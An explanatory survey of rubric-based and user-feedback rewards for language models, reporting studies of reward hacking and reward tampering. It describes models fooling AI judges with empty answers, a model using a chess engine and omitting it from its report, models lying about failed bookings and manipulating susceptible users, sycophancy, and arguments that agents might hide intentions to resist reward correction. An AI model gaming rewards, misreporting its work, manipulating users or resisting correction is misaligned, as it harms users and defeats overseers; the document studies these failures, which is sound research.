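where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria per question.

### Two weightings of one rubric

One of their rubrics concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the safe course is to give only about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric gives each criterion a numerical weight and a category. In one version of training, the researchers replaced the numbers with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. The table applies both sets of weights to two invented answers, leaving out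 one criterion about a mistake that both answers avoid.

| Criterion | Rubric's number | Weight by category | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units at first | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to give only part of the dose | 4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the arithmetic | 3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
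| Interprets the test for acidity | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | No |

With the rubric's numbers, A scores 16/22, or 0.73, and B scores 15/22, or 0.68. With the category weights, A scores 3.0/4.4, or 0.68, and B scores 3.1/4.4, or 0.70. Training on the category weights would therefore favour B, which omits how much to give first.

Gunjal and colleagues found that such weighted sums "can be brittle". They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. With a single rating, nobody chooses the exact trade-offs or can look them up. The weights may matter less on average than in the example, since deleting the category labels in one test slightly raised the trained model's score, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

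On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria, models trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. Some of the HealthBench gain may come from fitting one particular judge, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test, although the comparison models had the same advantage. In a separate HealthBench experiment, training on rubrics written with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as training on physicians' own rubrics (34.8%), while rubrics written without a reference answer led to 32.0%.

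### Rewards that a program checks

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing an answer with a known correct one or by running code against tests. This amounts to a rubric with a single criterion. The program gives the same answer the same score every time, and flattery in the answer doesn't change the score.

A program check also ignores everything it can't match. A program that searched for "150" in the bicarbonate answer would accept a lucky guess, or advice to give 150 units in four minutes. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining program checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

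In 2023, the robotics system Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions. It gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, trained agents on the reward functions, and returned the training statistics so that GPT-4 could improve the functions. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But Eureka selected the best reward using a measure of success that people had written, so it mainly automated shaping and left people to define the task. Text2Reward (2023) let users describe faults in words between rounds. DrEureka (2024) also chose how to vary the simulated physics, and trained a robot dog that could balance on a real yoga ball.

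AI judges have taken over some of the answer-checking that programs did, because exact matching rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare each answer with a reference solution. During one training run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, or pieces of words. The model had learned to write only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these answers correct.

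The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as answers to a set of general questions.

| Judge | Average over the ten | Most successful empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
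| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model earns more reward from empty answers than from real attempts if the judge accepts the empty answers more often. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, this is true for any model that solves fewer than about 70% of the problems. With o1, it is true only for problems that the model almost never solves, so empty answers can still earn more reward on hard tasks.

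Zhao and colleagues retrained the last judge in the table by adding 20,000 examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. Each added example was only the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong. The retrained judge rejected nearly all the empty answers, including ones it hadn't seen, and still agreed closely with people on real answers. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably prevent empty answers from being accepted. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models.

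### What models learn from a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for failures that are harder to spot than empty answers. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

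| Subject | Wrong credits with the weak judge, start to end | Wrong credits with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

In about a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In about a fifth, the answer was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in almost the same proportions.

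With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities converge. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of when the three-model panel's score peaked.

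A better judge can't fully make up for a rubric that leaves something out. After training with the strong judge, leading models using the medical rubric picked the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they picked the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality also fell, but only about half as much as after training with the weak judge.

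The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain. It is easier to list facts to include than all the ways an answer could be misleading or long-winded. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to see a healthcare provider, which a stock disclaimer satisfies. This explanation rests on a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on rebalanced rubrics. AI models judged the answers to have got worse, and the researchers had compared these models with human experts on individual criteria, which is a different task from judging overall quality.

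Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this uncertainty by building a known flaw into the judge. They added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself, and also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, while the score without it stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

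Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then strengthened the feature along with answer quality. In the two settings without exploitation, the model probably produced the feature too rarely to learn from the bonus.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, proposed removing a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, and found that removing 30% to 50% worked best. The method takes little extra work, but it can't supply a missing criterion. If the criteria have equal weights and the same number remain at each step, the average reward for any answer is the same as with the full rubric. The best policy is then also the same, so any benefit must come from the course of training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training starts, which at least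 addresses the problem of missing criteria.

### Verdicts that change on a second run

An AI judge can also give different results when it repeats the same comparison. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice under identical conditions, using the setting that should make its output most repeatable. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, but 21.2% of the individual results switched between win, tie and loss. The result changed for 43.4% of tied prompts, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

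New instructions added to this variation. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of results differed from the original set-up, although the overall score again barely changed. Asking for a verdict without reasoning made the results much more repeatable, with 5.6% changing on a rerun, but it raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%.

Rubrics seem to make AI judges more consistent. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), repeated yes-or-no judgements of the same answers agreed at a rate of 0.983, though the test covered only ten answers. A judge is probably more consistent when answering a narrow question about one criterion than when choosing between two whole essays. For longer work by AI agents, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) still found "substantial noise" in leading models' rubric checks.

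Random errors in the reward do limited harm in training, because they mostly cancel over many updates and slow learning more than they redirect it. Errors that consistently favor the same thing do more harm, and a judge that gives the same verdict every time can still make them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria while leaving the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed in the cases involving Gemma and 32.2% in those involving Llama, both open-weight models. In the rest, the verdict evidently depended on something other than the criterion.

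The choice of judge is therefore part of the specification. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. The final scores differed by up to 0.043, about as much as the smallest gain from training (0.039). Training with some judges also made answers longer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of answers that reached the 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%.

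Averaging two judges gave 0.307, worse than using the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the largest disagreements raised the result to 0.347, and also giving more weight to whichever judge was more confident raised it to 0.364, the best result. Like any ensemble, combining judges removes only errors they don't share.

### A phrase with two readings

Instructions can also be ambiguous to the model that has to follow them. In November 2026, Hoang repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. Astra used a chess engine in 20 of 20 runs, won 19 of them and never mentioned the engine in its final report. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's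 own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 runs and lost them all. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to 1 run in 10.

Astra received both wordings as instructions after it had been trained, so the result isn't direct evidence about training rewards. Hoang takes the result as a sign that Astra had misread the task and wasn't knowingly breaking a rule. That is plausible, since developers train such models to use tools, but Astra may also have taken the definition as a hint that the testers cared about engine use. A commenter points out that Hoang tried 41 wordings to find the best ones, while an ordinary user has to get the wording right the first time.

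### Rewards that users steer

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose letting user instructions shape the reward during training. They argue that ratings limit an agent to strategies its raters can appreciate, because raters judge an action before seeing its consequences. They would base rewards on measured outcomes instead, and let users decide which measurements count. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. Training would then adjust the network according to the user's later satisfaction.

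Suppose the reward is 1 for every thousand steps and 1 for every hour of sleep. A plan with 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep scores 18, and one with 8,000 steps and 8 hours scores 16. The agent recommends the first, and the user reports being exhausted. If the network raises the weight on sleep to 3 in response, the plans score 30 and 32, and the agent switches to the second. A few such reports could steer a lot of learning from measurements. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a bad reward this way before it did serious harm, though they give "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

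Steven Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind will be powerful but thinks the plan for controlling them fails. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he asks what would maximise such rewards. An agent could raise a step count by forcing the user to exercise, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent whose reward is a Spanish exam result in five years' time could gather money and bribe the examiner. Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination rewards behaviour like this.

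He accepts that noticing a fault and editing the reward works well today and will keep working for a while. He argues that it will stop working once an agent can plan well enough to treat the edit as an obstacle and hide its intentions until nobody can change the reward. Silver and Sutton's safeguard depends on the user noticing the problem and the agent allowing the correction.

Byrnes also stresses, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), that reward functions are written in code, not natural language. Rubrics weaken that point, because a judge can apply a sentence that no programmer could turn into code. But he expects AIs to keep gaming rewards that include any learned component, just in different ways, and the experiments with judges fit that prediction so far. His claim that every option is dangerous is much less certain because, like his prediction about scheming, it concerns a kind of AI that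 nobody has built. He still thinks a safe reward function probably exists.

One way to limit the danger is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would then gain little from amassing money or resisting correction. But it would also lose the ability to plan over months and years, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want.

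## Can an agent influence the inputs that set its reward?

Silver and Sutton propose letting a user's satisfaction adjust an agent's reward function while the agent is learning. The agent's actions affect what the user reports, and therefore how the reward function changes. If one possible reward function is easier to score well on than another, the agent may get more reward by steering the adjustment towards the easier one than by doing the task well. An agent might also tamper directly with the code or sensors that deliver its reward, but steering can increase its reward even when those work as designed.

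### Asking the right parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker reward is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor reward yields 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so if it maximises whatever reward it ends up with, it asks its mother. It learns nothing from her answer, which it already knew, and in effect chooses its own reward by choosing which parent to ask.

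To define the problem in general, let P(R|h) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after history h, which is everything the agent has done and observed. Under a policy π, the average reward function that the agent ends up with is

Σ P(h|π) · P(R|h) · R, summed over all complete histories h and reward functions R

The process is riggable if the agent can change this average by choosing a different policy, and unriggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Which description fits the child's case depends on what the child knows about its parents.

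| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

With separate coin tosses, the child can't improve its odds, but its choice of parent still decides the result whenever the parents would disagree. This weaker influence can also do damage. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two rewards, so that it earns a reward if the other side wins. The agent still has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and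 a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But after pressing the switch, the agent can earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an available alternative under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because doing so earns 9 and asking the father earns 1. Yet asking the father would have earned 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of the reward functions.

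They also trained agents in a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid asking them. Without an answer, it gave each career a weight of one half, so going straight to the banker's money gave it a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it had asked, only the doctor reward would have counted, and it would have received less than 1.

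The agents in these examples know, or can learn by repetition, how each action affects their reward. A less capable agent might never discover that it can influence the inputs that set its reward. Assistance games avoid this problem in principle, because the person's reward is fixed and the robot can learn it but not change it. That protection depends on the person's preferences staying the same.

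### When the person changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a reward function that depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change that state.

One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first one the system shows him scores −100 but converts him, so each later one scores 100. Without discounting, the total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

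The mathematics alone can't determine which of Bob's preferences should count, though his original one may seem the obvious choice. The same numbers could describe a pupil who hates the first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can make the same influence seem desirable.

In their example, Alice tells her AI assistant, for the sake of her health, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. If the assistant refuses, it respects her plan but denies her the right to change her mind. Following an earlier preference can also leave a person worse off, as in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into that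 life and keep him there.

People's judgement often improves with experience, which is a reason to favour their later preferences. But an assistant trained to maximise Alice's later satisfaction could soothe her worries about her health until she was truly content with fast food, an outcome that might have horrified her beforehand.

A third candidate is Alice's considered preference, meaning what she would want if she were well informed and free of bias. But someone has to decide what counts as bias, and Alice may never reach that state of mind. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will settle such cases. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

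### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would lead a model to influence the inputs that set its reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Llama talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

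The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the travel task, the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use in users who wanted approval.

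The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave the other 98% sound advice. So small a share is enough because adapting to each user still earns more reward. If 98 users in 100 reward sound advice and two reward encouragement, giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, but adapting to each user earns 100. Training can strengthen this behavior even if the model doesn't reason about its reward the way reward-seeking models do.

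The safeguards they tested gave mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** Ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.
- **Filtering with an AI judge.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.
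- **Testing afterwards.** Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model.

Filtering may have failed partly because the judge missed borderline conversations. In the therapy and political settings, training on these conversations alone made the model consistently harmful.

The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. The users were simulated, and the researchers call the set-up for advice on risky choices unrealistic. The models were also small and from 2024, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

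### What real users reward

Later studies of real users support parts of this account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart. They added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, each with at least a million prompts.

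| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every message. This is clear evidence of reward hacking on real feedback, but it doesn't show that the chatbot changed what its users wanted. The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%.

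*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the 2025 preprint, participants also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. Training on such ratings would therefore favour the replies that reduced this willingness.

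Anthropic's own data support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to regret acting on the model's advice, which suggests that people give low ratings only to harm they notice. The comparison can't show that the risky replies caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated safer replies.

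High ratings for such replies don't always carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues also used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. The chosen replies were about as harmful as the average reply.

Comparison data are similarly mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but it rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. For such claims in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Across 14 models, adding a matching user profile just before the question raised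 inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, as the targeting in Williams and colleagues' study would suggest.

Some flattery develops before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of their flattery score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned from fixed datasets, so the result is weak evidence about training on live reactions, as in the GPT-4o update. Still, a flattering model isn't proof of faulty user feedback.

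The results look worse when audience approval is the main target. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Remedies and their costs

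One remedy is to learn the reward from a fixed body of evidence. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't influence. If someone will write the reward function in an hour's time, the agent can write it first. They also suggest using the reward function that people would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, in which case the agent can still write its own but gains nothing by doing so.

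In the grid experiment, this meant fixing the mother's answer as the correct one. When each parent's answer was decided by a separate coin toss, the agent that had to use the mother's answer earned 5.0 on average. An agent free to choose which parent to ask went to the father, who was nearer, and earned 2.45 when scored against the mother's answer.

To prevent an agent from influencing the inputs that set its reward, developers must define in advance what counts as evidence, and people can't correct the reward later. Armstrong and colleagues accept that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want to correct mistakes as they appear therefore have to accept some risk that the agent will influence those inputs.

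Another approach lets learning continue but has the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. If Bob dislikes conspiracy theories now, the agent counts converting him as a loss, even if he would enjoy them afterwards. But if Bob already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the agent's best plan is to keep him believing them and to win him back if he changes his mind. The agent may also still influence people as a means to an end, as the reluctant poet's case shows. A variant judges plans by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This allows for natural changes of mind, but it gives the agent no reason to help people develop better preferences than those.

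Developers can also penalise or forbid influence. Carroll and colleagues analyse a strict ban, under which the person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. A tutor or therapy chatbot with no influence would also be useless. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence whenever every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of inaction. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so in his case the system must still do nothing.

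Shortening the agent's planning horizon is less restrictive, and a system that plans only one step ahead gains no reward by converting Bob. But some influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system has more incentive to use it than a far-sighted one. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the manipulation appeared in conversations only one or two turns long.
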